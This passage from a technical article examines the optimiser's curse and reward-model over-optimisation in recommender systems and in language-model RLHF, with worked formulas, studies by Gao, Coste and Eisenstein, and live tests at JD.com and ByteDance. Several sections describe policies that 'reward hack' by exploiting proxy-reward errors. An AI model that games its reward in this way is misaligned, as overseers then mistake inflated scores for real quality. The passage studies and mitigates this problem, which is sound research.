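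Jeunen tested this on ZOZOTOWN's campaign for men's items, using the random policy's log to estimate the value of the Thompson sampling policy. He combined the doubly robust estimator, self-normalised IPS and a version of IPS that subtracts a constant from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards. The combined confidence interval was 47% as wide as the narrowest of the three individual intervals, and it included the true value. Narrowing the best single estimator's interval that much would take about four and a half times as much data. The gains were smaller in the shop's other campaigns.

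The formula works because each of these estimators is unbiased, at least in large logs with known propensities and adequate overlap. Their errors are then sampling errors, whose covariance $\Sigma$ can be estimated from the log. A reward model's bias doesn't appear in $\Sigma$. In a simulation, Jeunen included a direct method whose reward model was too high by 0.0025. It helped with small logs, but at around a million events its confidence interval was so narrow that the bias dominated, and the formula gave it so much weight that the combined estimate became less accurate too. An ensemble of reward models weighted in this way would favour the member with the most stable predictions, which could easily be one that ignores the differences between users.

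When propensities are available, a team can average the ensemble's predictions, put the average into the doubly robust estimator and combine the result with the IPS estimates. The estimator's correction then removes some of the error that the members share, but only on recommendations that the log contains. Without propensities, the evaluator has only the reward models, and weighting them equally is a sensible default. A company with a record of past A/B tests could choose better weights by comparing each member's old scores with the live results, which would show the members' biases and how often they are wrong together.

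## What happens when policies are chosen or trained to please the judge?

An ensemble's average and spread describe the judge's errors on policies that engineers built without using its scores. Once a company uses the scores to choose or train a policy, the errors on that policy are no longer typical, and the judge tends to overrate it. If engineers choose the highest-scoring of several policies, they often pick one that the judge happened to overrate. Training a policy to raise its score pushes it towards recommendations that the judge overrates, including some that no earlier policy would have made.

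### Lucky errors

Suppose a shop's live policy and $N$ candidates all have a true click rate of 5%. The judge's errors on the candidates are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 percentage points. Any single candidate's score is right on average. The shop picks the highest score, however, and the average error in the highest of $N$ scores is

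$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\varphi(z)\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $z$. Any of the $N$ candidates can win, and the winner has to beat $N-1$ others.

| Candidates | Average inflation | Winner's average score | Apparent gain over live policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00% | 0% |
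| 3 | 0.85σ | 5.42% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 5.58% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 5.77% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 6.25% | 25% |

The true gain is zero in every row. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) assumes only that scores are right on average, not that they are normally distributed. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best policy, whose score on average equals its true value. That value is at least as high as the winner's true value. The winner's score is therefore, on average, at least its true value, and usually higher.

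The inflation grows slowly as the number of candidates, $N$, increases. The average inflation never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations, a classical limit that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis. For a million equally good candidates, the average is about 4.9 standard deviations, less than twice the average for a hundred.

The winner's score is inflated most when the candidates are equally good. Smith and Winkler also simulated three alternatives with evenly spaced true values, but their published figures were too low, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them. With a spacing of one σ, the winner's score is too high by 0.54σ (the original paper had 0.22σ), and the best alternative wins 73% of the time. With a spacing of three σ, the inflation is only 0.07σ.

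Inflation is also smaller when a judge's errors on different policies are correlated. If its errors on any two policies have correlation $\rho$, the shared part shifts every score equally and cannot affect which policy wins, so the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of a hundred policies is overstated by 0.40 points instead of 1.25. A different correlation limits an ensemble, the one between its members' errors on the same policy. Five members whose errors correlate at 0.5 would reduce σ from 0.5 to 0.39 points, and the best of a hundred would still be overstated by 0.97 points if errors were independent across policies.

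### Why the winner can still be a good choice

The curse makes the winner's score too high, but the shop may still have chosen well. Suppose the candidates' true click rates also vary, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.5 points around a mean $\mu$ of 5%. On average, the highest-scoring of ten candidates has a score of 6.09% and a true click rate of 5.54%. With a hundred candidates, these averages rise to 6.77% and 5.89%. Considering more candidates increases the overstatement but also leads to a better policy.

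Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each score with what one would have expected before seeing it. If true values and errors are both normal, the expected true value of a policy with score $s$ is

$$\mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

In this example the fraction is one half, so a score of 6.77% gives an estimate of 5.89%. The adjustment can change the order of the candidates only if some are harder to judge than others, and so have a larger σ. For example, an unusual candidate that scores 6.8% with a σ of 1 point has an expected value of 5.4%, while a familiar one that scores 6.4% with a σ of 0.3 points has an expected value of 6.0%.

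Ben-Haim asks where the distributions in this remedy would come from. A company with many past A/B tests can estimate how much its candidates usually differ. Estimating σ is harder, because an ensemble's spread leaves out errors its members share.

### Choosing for every user

So far the shop has chosen once among finished policies. A recommendation policy also chooses at every request, and if it chooses using the judge's predictions, the curse applies to each choice.

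Suppose a shop has 100 items, and every user would click each item 5% of the time. The judge's errors for different user-item pairs are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If a policy picks items without reference to the judge, the errors cancel over a million users and its estimated click rate is 5.00%. If it shows each user the item with the highest predicted click rate, its estimated click rate is 6.25%, but its true click rate is still 5%. A larger sample of users does not reduce this error, because the policy chose each user's item partly for its positive error. It only narrows the confidence interval around 6.25%.

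In *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, Jeunen and Goethals identified the optimiser's curse as a problem for recommendation. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that modern policies make the problem much worse because they use detailed information about each individual to choose an action. Training the policy without the evaluation outcomes is enough to avoid the curse in that paper's setting, where the evaluator reweights real outcomes instead of predicting them.

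The doubly robust correction does not remove this kind of luck if the policy is trained on the same rows used to estimate its value. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies policies that pick a fixed number of cases to treat. When such a policy learns from those rows, it favours cases whose outcomes were high by chance. Training only the reward model on separate rows does not fix this. The model predicts ordinary outcomes for the selected cases, and the correction adds the difference between the better recorded outcomes and these predictions to the policy's estimated value.

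### Search

Luck can inflate the top candidate's score only so much, because the judge's errors on the candidates come from a fixed distribution. Comparing more candidates draws more samples from that distribution, whereas training a policy against the judge changes it.

In the earlier example of two identical coats, an item-level judge that adjusts for position scores the page with both coats at 9%, although its true click rate is 6%. It correctly scores a coat above an umbrella at 8%. If a policy shows the double-coat page on a share $q$ of requests and the better page otherwise, then in percentage points

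$$\text{score} = 8 + q \qquad\qquad \text{true value} = 8 - 2q$$

A policy designed without the judge might show two identical coats on 1% of pages. It would score 8.01% and earn 7.98%, so the fault would hardly matter. Training on the score rewards every increase in $q$, the share of such pages, until the policy scores 9% and earns 6%. Five item-level models with different seeds would all make the same mistake, so the ensemble would show no disagreement.

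*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) limits how much luck alone can inflate the selected option's score. Let $v$ be an upper limit on the variance of the ensemble's average error (strictly, a parameter that also limits how often large errors occur). For $K$ options whose errors average zero, the selected option's score overstates its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, and its true quality falls short of the best available option's by at most twice that on average. Both limits still hold when a search chooses new options in response to earlier scores, provided that each new option's error averages zero and is no more variable than before, given everything the search has already seen.

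Training on the score breaks this condition. After double-coat pages have scored well for a few rounds, the next proposal is more likely to be a double-coat page, and the judge's average error on that proposal is positive.

The difference also shows in how the true value changes as policies are chosen or trained for higher scores. When true values and errors are normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, as in the comparison of ten and a hundred candidates. A true value that rises and then falls as the score keeps climbing suggests a cause other than lucky errors of this simple kind.

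### From comparing a few policies to reinforcement learning

The score's error depends on how strongly a company optimizes its policies for that score. Optimization is weakest when the company compares a few policies that engineers designed for other reasons. With five equally good candidates, the winner's score is too high by 1.16σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the scoring error, and by less if their scores share most of their error.

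Tuning settings on the score is a stronger form of selection. An engineer might try 200 combinations of settings, such as how much to favour new items and how much to vary each page. If the judge's errors on these were independent, the best score would be inflated by about 2.7σ. Neighbouring settings produce similar pages, so the real figure is probably lower. But automatic tuning methods also search for high scores by trying new settings near those that scored well, though only along the few dimensions that the settings control.

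A company can also generate many slates for each user and show the one the judge scores highest, which is called *best-of-n* selection. This method makes a new choice at every request, so it can exploit errors in the judge's scores that are specific to one user and one slate. But it can only show slates that the generator produces.

Reinforcement learning removes that restriction. In each round, the policy produces recommendations, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each round starts from the policy changed by the last, so after thousands of rounds the policy may routinely produce slates that it would almost never have produced at the start, and the log may contain nothing like them.

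### A large model in place of people

The most careful measurements of this problem come from research on language models. In this research, the policy is a language model, a request is a prompt, and the policy's output is a written response. The reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. Measuring over-optimisation by asking people to rate responses throughout training would take an enormous number of ratings.

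Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labelling by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and optimised policies against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any response immediately, they could track its score, which the experiment treated as the true reward, while the proxy's score rose.

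They measured the change in the policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is than the original one to give the responses it gives. If a policy always gives a response that the original gave 1% of the time, the divergence for that prompt is ln 100, or 4.6. For best-of-$n$ selection, the divergence is approximately

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

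which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold scores followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the original policy, $\alpha$ is how much the policy gains per unit of $d$ before over-optimisation matters, and $\beta$ is how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both values depend on the optimisation method. For example, if best-of-$n$ had $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ (invented values), the gain would peak at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and fall to zero at $d = 5$. The peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses.

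Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for 60,000 well. The reinforcement-learning formula has not been tested this way at that scale, and it fails near the origin, where its slope would be infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\alpha$ term's shortfall from the proxy's score to selection on noise in that score, and most of the $\beta$ term to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. Larger proxies had smaller $\beta$ values. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no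 clean formula for the effect of data size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out this gap.

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the original policy. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings.

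Divergence is also a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, since a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. More optimisation pressure therefore need not produce a worse final policy, if someone can tell where the gold score peaks.

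### Training against an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a similar arrangement to test whether five reward models are harder to exploit than one. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and each ensemble member had 44 million in the main experiments. All five members learned from the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in random seed. In one version of the data, every label matched the gold model's preference. In the other, they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree with one another at about that rate.

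They compared three of the rules for combining scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance across members. For best-of-$n$ with up to 12,500 responses, all three improved the final gold score over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the two more cautious rules did not.

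Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopped it only when the team added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The benefit of adding reward models to the ensemble levelled off at four or five.

With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores rose about 2.5-fold during training when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the reward included the variance penalty. This suggests why caution helped, since training on the mean had moved the policy towards responses that only some members overrated.

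Disagreement among the reward models is a useful warning about a policy if engineers built the policy without considering that disagreement. But if they trained the policy to avoid disagreement, the same models will agree about the finished policy whether or not the models are right.

### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues' experiment used random label noise. Human preferences also contain regular patterns, and every member of an ensemble can learn the same error from them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) looked for such shared errors using real training data for three tasks: answering as a helpful assistant, summarising online posts, and writing summaries that stay true to the source.

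They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model on the task data with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. A *pretrain ensemble* combined reward models built from different pretrained models, while a *finetune ensemble* combined the five built from the same one.

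The 25 models looked interchangeable on held-out data. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on online-post summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they made different choices more than half the time on the summary and assistant tasks. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this disagreement. Similarly, reward models can fit a shop's log equally well but predict different responses to a new policy.

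A larger reward model then compared the selected summaries with those the policy produced before optimisation. When the ensemble used the largest members and averaged their scores, this model's preference for the selected summaries depended on how the members differed from one another.

| Reward used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% |
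| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% |

When policies were trained by reinforcement learning against a single reward model, the larger model's scores for them often declined. With pretrain ensembles, this happened only when the members were the smallest size. The larger model had been trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it might have shared their errors. The team therefore also evaluated the policies with a different language model that had not been trained on that data. Its evaluations also showed that ensembles helped, but they showed more over-optimisation. An offline judge may likewise share errors with the reward model used to train the policy if both learned from the same log.

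Some faults persisted with every ensemble. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, compared with about 50% of the assistants' responses after training. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and omitted numbers, presumably because a vague sentence is harder to contradict. All ensemble members scored these changes as improvements, so neither their average score nor their disagreement could discourage the changes.

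Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree mainly about cases close to those where the training data are ambiguous. Far from the data, the members may all extend the same trend. After enough optimisation, for example, a slight preference for longer summaries in the training pairs becomes a strong preference for summaries longer than any rater saw.

### What later work has confirmed

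Later papers have reproduced the rise and fall of the true reward. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found it with another family of models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it even in methods that train a policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, but so did a simple parabola in $d$, so the general shape is much better established than the exact formula.

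*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) also reproduced the benefit of ensembles, using ten small decision-tree models that take a language model's representations of text as input. The benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong, which fits Coste and colleagues' finding that ensembles help more when labels are noisy.

The combining rule seems to matter less than earlier work suggested. Eisenstein and colleagues found small differences between rules, with the plain mean usually at or near the top and the minimum generally worse than the alternatives. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) also found that the rules performed similarly when new preferences were repeatedly collected and the reward model retrained. The most robust approach was to pool the preferences from all rounds and restart the policy from its original version each time. How the ensemble members come to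 differ probably deserves more attention than how to combine them.

Running five full reward models during training takes a lot of compute, so much of the newer work is on substitutes that need less. *Scalable Ensembling* gave one shared network three small output layers, and the policy did better than with a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of small add-on weights inside the network were harder to exploit than separate output layers. Another approach averages the parameters of several models into one. In the iterated experiments, averaging had no significant advantage over an ensemble, except at moderate distances from the original policy.

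Other methods change what the policy optimises. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum of the rewards implied by several trained policies, and *From Curiosity to Caution* selects outputs pessimistically in best-of-$n$ sampling. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion that an ensemble reduces exploitation but cannot eliminate it without further information about unfamiliar responses.

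Most of this evidence comes from reward models that are small by 2026 standards, with 70 and 160 million parameters in the iterated experiments. The studies also rarely use human ratings as the final test, so a fault shared by the reward models and their larger evaluator would go unnoticed.

### What carries over to recommendation

The optimiser's curse carries over completely, because it follows from choosing the largest of several noisy numbers. The logic of search also carries over, since training against any fixed model with exploitable errors tends to raise the score through those errors as well as through real improvements. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not transfer, and even the horizontal axis of Gao and colleagues' curves, which is based on KL divergence, may be undefined. If the live policy always shows a user the coat and the new policy always shows the umbrella, the KL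 divergence is infinite, because the live policy gave the umbrella a probability of zero. Recommender teams have to describe the distance with measures of overlap instead.

A language reward model is pretrained on a vast amount of text, so it can judge a sentence it has never seen by the meaning of the words. A recommendation reward model that identifies items only by number, without descriptions or pictures, learns about each item only from the users who saw it. Suppose a shop has 10,000 rare items, each shown 12 times, with a true click rate of 5%. About 200 of them will receive three or more clicks by chance, an observed rate of at least 25%. A reward model that fits these rates closely will overrate those items, and a policy trained against it will show them widely. Chance in the data may therefore account for more of the judge's exploitable error in recommendation than in language.

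An ensemble whose members differ only in random seed gives little protection against overrating an item that got lucky clicks, because every member learns from the same clicks. Training each member on a different resample of users makes them disagree about that item, so subtracting the spread of their predictions lowers its score. Without that subtraction, the average prediction stays too high, because an item with three lucky clicks still has three on average in the resampled logs.

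Ensemble members may be able to differ more in recommendation than in language modeling, because training five recommendation models from scratch often takes far less compute than pretraining five language models. A team loses this advantage if all five recommendation models use the same pretrained representation of users and items, because they then resemble an ensemble finetuned from a single pretrained model.

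Training also has fewer outputs to search when a policy fills one slot from 80 items than when a language model can write almost any text. The judge can overrate some of the 80 items, but training cannot go beyond them to find other overrated options. This protection largely disappears for slates, because training can search a vast number of combinations for ones that the judge overrates.

Feedback is sparser and less direct in recommendation than in the language experiments, where every comparison had a label, even if a quarter of the labels were wrong. Most impressions in a shop's log lead to no click, which is a much weaker sign of what the user prefers. The training data also start further from the policy being optimised. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on responses sampled from the policies they were about to optimise, whereas a recommender's log reflects the live policy, and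 a new candidate can be far from that data before any optimisation begins.

The gold score is the hardest part to reproduce for recommendations. Gao and colleagues could see the true reward start to fall because their gold model could score any new response immediately. A company training a real chatbot can pay people to rate new responses. Paid raters can't label an unseen slate, because the label is what a particular user would have done on a particular visit. A rater can say whether an umbrella looks relevant, but not whether that user would have clicked it. A company training a recommendation policy offline therefore sees only the judge's score rising, and it needs a live experiment to measure each point on the true reward curve.

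Regular launches partly make up for this. After each launch, the company can retrain the reward model on the new policy's log, which contains users' actual responses to recommendations where the previous judge could only estimate them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total movement $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, would raise the final reward by $\beta d \ln k$. They assume that the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up. The gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so retraining would reduce the damage from unfamiliar recommendations but not the inflation from lucky errors, because each new reward model has its own errors.

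## What has happened in recommender systems that were trained against reward models?

ByteDance and JD.com both trained recommendation policies against reward models and then tested them on live users. At each company, the policy with the higher reward-model score produced a smaller gain with users than a rival policy, although neither comparison is clean. The problem is easiest to see in a simulation, where researchers can measure a policy's true reward.

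### Caution in a simulator

In 2021, Jeunen and Goethals applied the optimiser's curse to recommendation, using RecoGym, a simulator of product recommendation in online advertising. Ordinary policies of the kind they studied show each user the item with the highest predicted click rate. They proposed ranking items by a deliberately low prediction of that rate instead.

Their reward model was ridge regression, a linear model that pulls its estimates towards zero when data are scarce. Simple formulas give both the prediction and its uncertainty, so the method needs neither an ensemble nor propensities. In the simplest case the model learns one click rate per item. For an item with $c$ clicks in $n$ impressions,

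$$\text{prediction} = \frac{c}{n+k} \qquad\qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n+k}}$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the pull towards zero and $s$ is the typical deviation of a single response from the click rate. Take $k = 1$ and $s = 0.3$. An item with 3 clicks in 12 impressions has a prediction of 23% and an uncertainty of 8.3 percentage points. An item with 120 clicks in 1,200 impressions has a prediction of 10.0% and an uncertainty of 0.9 points. An ordinary policy would show the first item. If the policy subtracts twice the uncertainty, the scores become 6.4% and 8.3%, and it shows the second.

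*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Chen et al., 2023) reports that, in the simulations, this caution consistently narrowed the gap between the click rate the model predicted for the policy and its actual click rate. It could also significantly raise the actual click rate. Jeunen and Goethals saw the largest benefits when the logging policy had little randomness, the log was small and there were many items to choose from.

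The simulator supplied the clicks used to judge the policy, so the evaluation did not depend on the reward model. But simulated users respond as programmed, and the uncertainty formula assumes that the linear model has the right form. If responses depend on something the model leaves out, as in the earlier niche-item example, more data will reduce the estimated uncertainty but leave the prediction wrong.

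### A reward model that lost to item averages

Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders*, tried the less cautious approach on three public ratings datasets and a private one from Netflix. They started with a policy that imitates users by predicting the next item each one will choose, then trained it further against a reward model that predicts users' ratings.

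The reward model predicted ratings poorly. On all three public datasets, its squared error was larger than that of a rule that predicts each item's average rating for every user. The gap was wide for Amazon books (1.11 for the model and 0.73 for the rule), but the errors were almost equal on the larger of the two film datasets. On the Netflix data, the model's squared error was smaller than that of the item averages but larger than that of each user's own average. The model did better on absolute error, where it had the lowest error on two of the four datasets.

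The team used two training methods from language modelling. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that raises the reward model's score directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) normally learns from pairs of outputs that people have compared. Recommendation logs lack such pairs, so the team generated two recommendations at a time and used the reward model to choose the better one.

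The next table gives the reward model's average score for each policy's recommendations. It also gives the hit rate, which is how often a policy's top ten included an item that the user later rated at least 4.5 stars. The last column is the team's own method, which does not use the reward model.

| Dataset | Measure | Imitation only | PPO | DPO | Exponential weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, small | Reward score | 3.87 | 4.48 | 3.37 | 3.69 |
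| | Hit rate | 24.1% | 6.7% | 1.6% | 27.1% |
| Films, large | Reward score | 3.74 | 3.75 | 4.40 | 3.86 |
| | Hit rate | 30.4% | 21.4% | 3.7% | 32.4% |
| Books | Reward score | 4.28 | 4.45 | 4.86 | 4.34 |
| | Hit rate | 5.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 6.4% |

Chidambaram and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, another name for over-optimisation. The book results fit this well, since both methods raised the score while the hit rate collapsed. Reward hacking does not explain the DPO result on the small film dataset, where the score fell too, so something else must have gone wrong in that training run.

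The hit rate is also a doubtful measure of true quality because it is based on items that users found and rated in the past. Suppose a user would give at least 4.5 stars to 200 of the 3,706 films in the small dataset. The test counts only the one she happened to rate next, so a policy that recommended ten of the other 199 would score zero. The collapse therefore shows that the policies moved far from what users had been choosing. No live test checked whether users liked the new recommendations, but they probably wouldn't have, because the only reason to expect them to was a reward model that could not beat item averages.

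### Learning only from observed rewards

The alternative in the last column trains the policy to imitate the log, with more weight on items that users rated highly. It minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,r_i/\lambda}\,\log \pi(a_i \mid x_i)$$

where $r_i$ is the observed rating and $\lambda$ (here a setting called the temperature) controls how much ratings matter. At $\lambda = 1$, a five-star item counts about 7 times as much as a three-star one. At $\lambda = 0.5$, it counts about 55 times as much. A very large $\lambda$ gives every row almost the same weight, which is ordinary imitation. Hit rates and the other metrics peaked at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 to 1 and fell on either side, because a very small $\lambda$ lets a few lucky or careless ratings dominate.

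With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the result is

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,a)/\lambda}$$

which is also the policy that maximises average reward minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from the logging policy. Training never asks for the reward of an item that the log lacks, so the policy cannot exploit a reward model's guesses about such items. It can still exploit a bad label. If the logged reward were clicks, the method would give more weight to clickbait.

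The gains over imitation were moderate, with hit rates 7% to 13% higher in relative terms on the public datasets. Much of this gain came from using reward weights at all, rather than from making them exponential. On the small film dataset, the hit rate was 26.1% with weights proportional to the rating and 27.1% with exponential weights, a difference of 16 cases out of 1,530.

Chidambaram and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse than the logging policy the trained policy can be because of noisy ratings. With probability $1-\delta$, the loss is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2A/\delta)}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in a rating and $A$ is the number of items. The team considers the bound informative for large catalogues because it grows slowly with the number of items. But with 26,744 films, a $\sigma$ of half a star and a $\delta$ of 5%, it allows a loss of 5.3 stars on a five-star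 scale, so the experiments are better evidence for the method.

### Using the reward only where it seems reliable

Dropping the reward model also discards whatever it has learned correctly. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues at JD.com (2026) kept a reward model but limited its use. They trained a policy that generates a short code for each product it recommends. Their reward model was the click-prediction part of the company's existing ranking system, with an AUC of about 0.76. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of recommendations for one user, scores them all and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

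The team first tested how well the reward model could find the product a user had actually chosen. Among 50 candidates from the policy, the chosen product's average position was almost the same in the policy's ranking (15.8) and the reward model's (15.3). With 128 candidates, the reward model's ranking was slightly worse than the policy's. But in the 42% of cases where the policy had ranked the chosen product outside the top third of the 50, the reward model moved it from about 30th to about 19th.

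Part of that improvement comes from how the team selected the cases. A random order would put the chosen product at about 25th on average, so even shuffling would appear to help when the policy had put it 30th. The reward model still did better than shuffling. Xu and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the reward model also ranked the chosen product near the top, and the improvement doubled, but selecting cases this way was bound to increase it.

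Their method, AdaGRPO, applies the same two conditions during training. The policy always learns to imitate users' choices. It learns from the reward as well only if both of the following hold:

- The policy ranks the product the user chose outside the top third of the group.
- The reward model ranks that product in the top third, and ranks five decoys, taken from recommendations generated for other users, in the bottom tenth.

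In the test with 50 candidates, about 12% of cases met both conditions.

Training on the reward alone raised the reward model's click score by 9%, but the hit rate for the top ten fell from 11.01% to 10.39%, and the share of codes that matched no product rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. Mixing reward and imitation in fixed proportions raised the click score by 21% and left the hit rate at 11.06%. AdaGRPO reached a hit rate of 11.63%, with 0.27% of codes matching no product. The team's breakdown of AdaGRPO's gain over the fixed mixture is inconsistent with the overall hit rates. The average gain across five equal groups of test cases, divided by difficulty, is 0.05 points, but the overall gain is 0.57 points.

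JD.com then tested the fixed mixture and AdaGRPO on live users, comparing each with the production system at the time. Asterisks mark changes that were significant at the 5% level.

| Measure | Fixed mixture, 1–15 March | AdaGRPO, 24–31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Effective item page views | +0.09% | +0.43%* |
| Click-through rate | −0.09% | +0.27%* |
| Dwell time | +0.01% | +0.23%* |
| Product categories clicked | +0.16%* | +0.28%* |

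The reward model's click score was therefore 21% higher, but the click-through rate did not detectably change. This is the clearest result in the study because it doesn't depend on comparing the two tests. The evidence that AdaGRPO is better than the fixed mixture is weaker, because the tests ran in different weeks against different controls, and one significant result and one insignificant result do not by themselves establish a difference. Xu and colleagues give the same warning.

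They also trained on only one week of data, about 175,000 user histories. With ordinary GRPO, a larger training set made the hit rate drop sharply as the policy exploited the reward model, and the team has not found a robust remedy. Nobody has shown that the two conditions would be enough with the roughly 100 million histories the shop uses to train its imitation models.

### Three reward models at ByteDance

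*OneTrans-GSR* is the closest case to an ensemble, because ByteDance trained one policy against a single reward model and another against three, then ran both live. The policy fills a page in a shopping app with products, short videos, livestreams and advertisements. It replaced a system in which several generators proposed slates and a separate model picked one.

The reward model takes a slate in display order and scores it for clicks, orders and sales value. For sales value, it learns to distinguish slates that led to a sale from those that did not, with each sale weighted by its size. The score is the learned odds of a sale under this weighting. If one slate in 100 leads to a sale with a weight of 5, the odds are 5 to 99, or 0.0505, which is close to the average value of 0.05 per slate. ByteDance clips and rescales the weights and treats the score as a way to rank slates, without claiming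 that it predicts sales.

A model that takes the whole slate as input predicted logged clicks about as well as one that adds up predictions for single items, with AUCs of 0.8162 and 0.8154. But when the team swapped the first item with one near the end, the whole-slate model's sales score changed 15 times as much as the other's. Users never saw the altered slates, so the test measures how sensitive the models are to the swap but can't show which one is right.

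Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy composes 32 slates for the same request.
2. Three reward models score every slate. For clicks, orders and sales value separately, the system takes $\mu - 0.01\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the three scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.
3. A separate model, with no ensemble, scores the chance that the user buys again within 14 days.
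4. The system rescales each of the four scores across the 32 slates and combines them in a weighted geometric mean, so a slate that does very badly on one measure gets a low total.
5. Training makes the better slates more likely, with a further reward for following business preferences and a KL penalty.

The three models start from different random weights and train on alternating batches from the data stream, so each sees a different third of the data. But all the batches come from the same traffic and live system, so the same slates are missing from all three models' training data. All three also depend heavily on the earlier ranking stage's score. Without it, the reward model's AUC for orders fell by 7.7%.

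The penalty on disagreement is tiny. Scores are always positive, and the standard deviation of three positive numbers cannot exceed 1.74 times their mean. Subtracting $0.01\sigma$ therefore lowers a score by less than 2%, even if one model scores a slate high and the other two score it near zero. The penalty can change the order only of slates whose means are close. If the ensemble helped, most of the benefit probably came from averaging over three models.

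### A higher score and a smaller gain

ByteDance reports an offline gain for each policy: the average reward-model score of its slates compared with that of the slates the old system had shown for the same requests. The live test ran for a week and assigned users at random. The offline and live gains in sales value were:

| Reward used in training | Offline gain in sales score | Live gain in sales value per user |
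|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 33.70% | 1.41% |
| Three models, $\mu - 0.01\sigma$ | 28.70% | 2.63% |

Both live gains over the old system were significant. The two policies swapped order between the offline and live measures, as one would expect if the first policy had exploited errors in its single reward model. *OneTrans-GSR* offers this only as a possible explanation.

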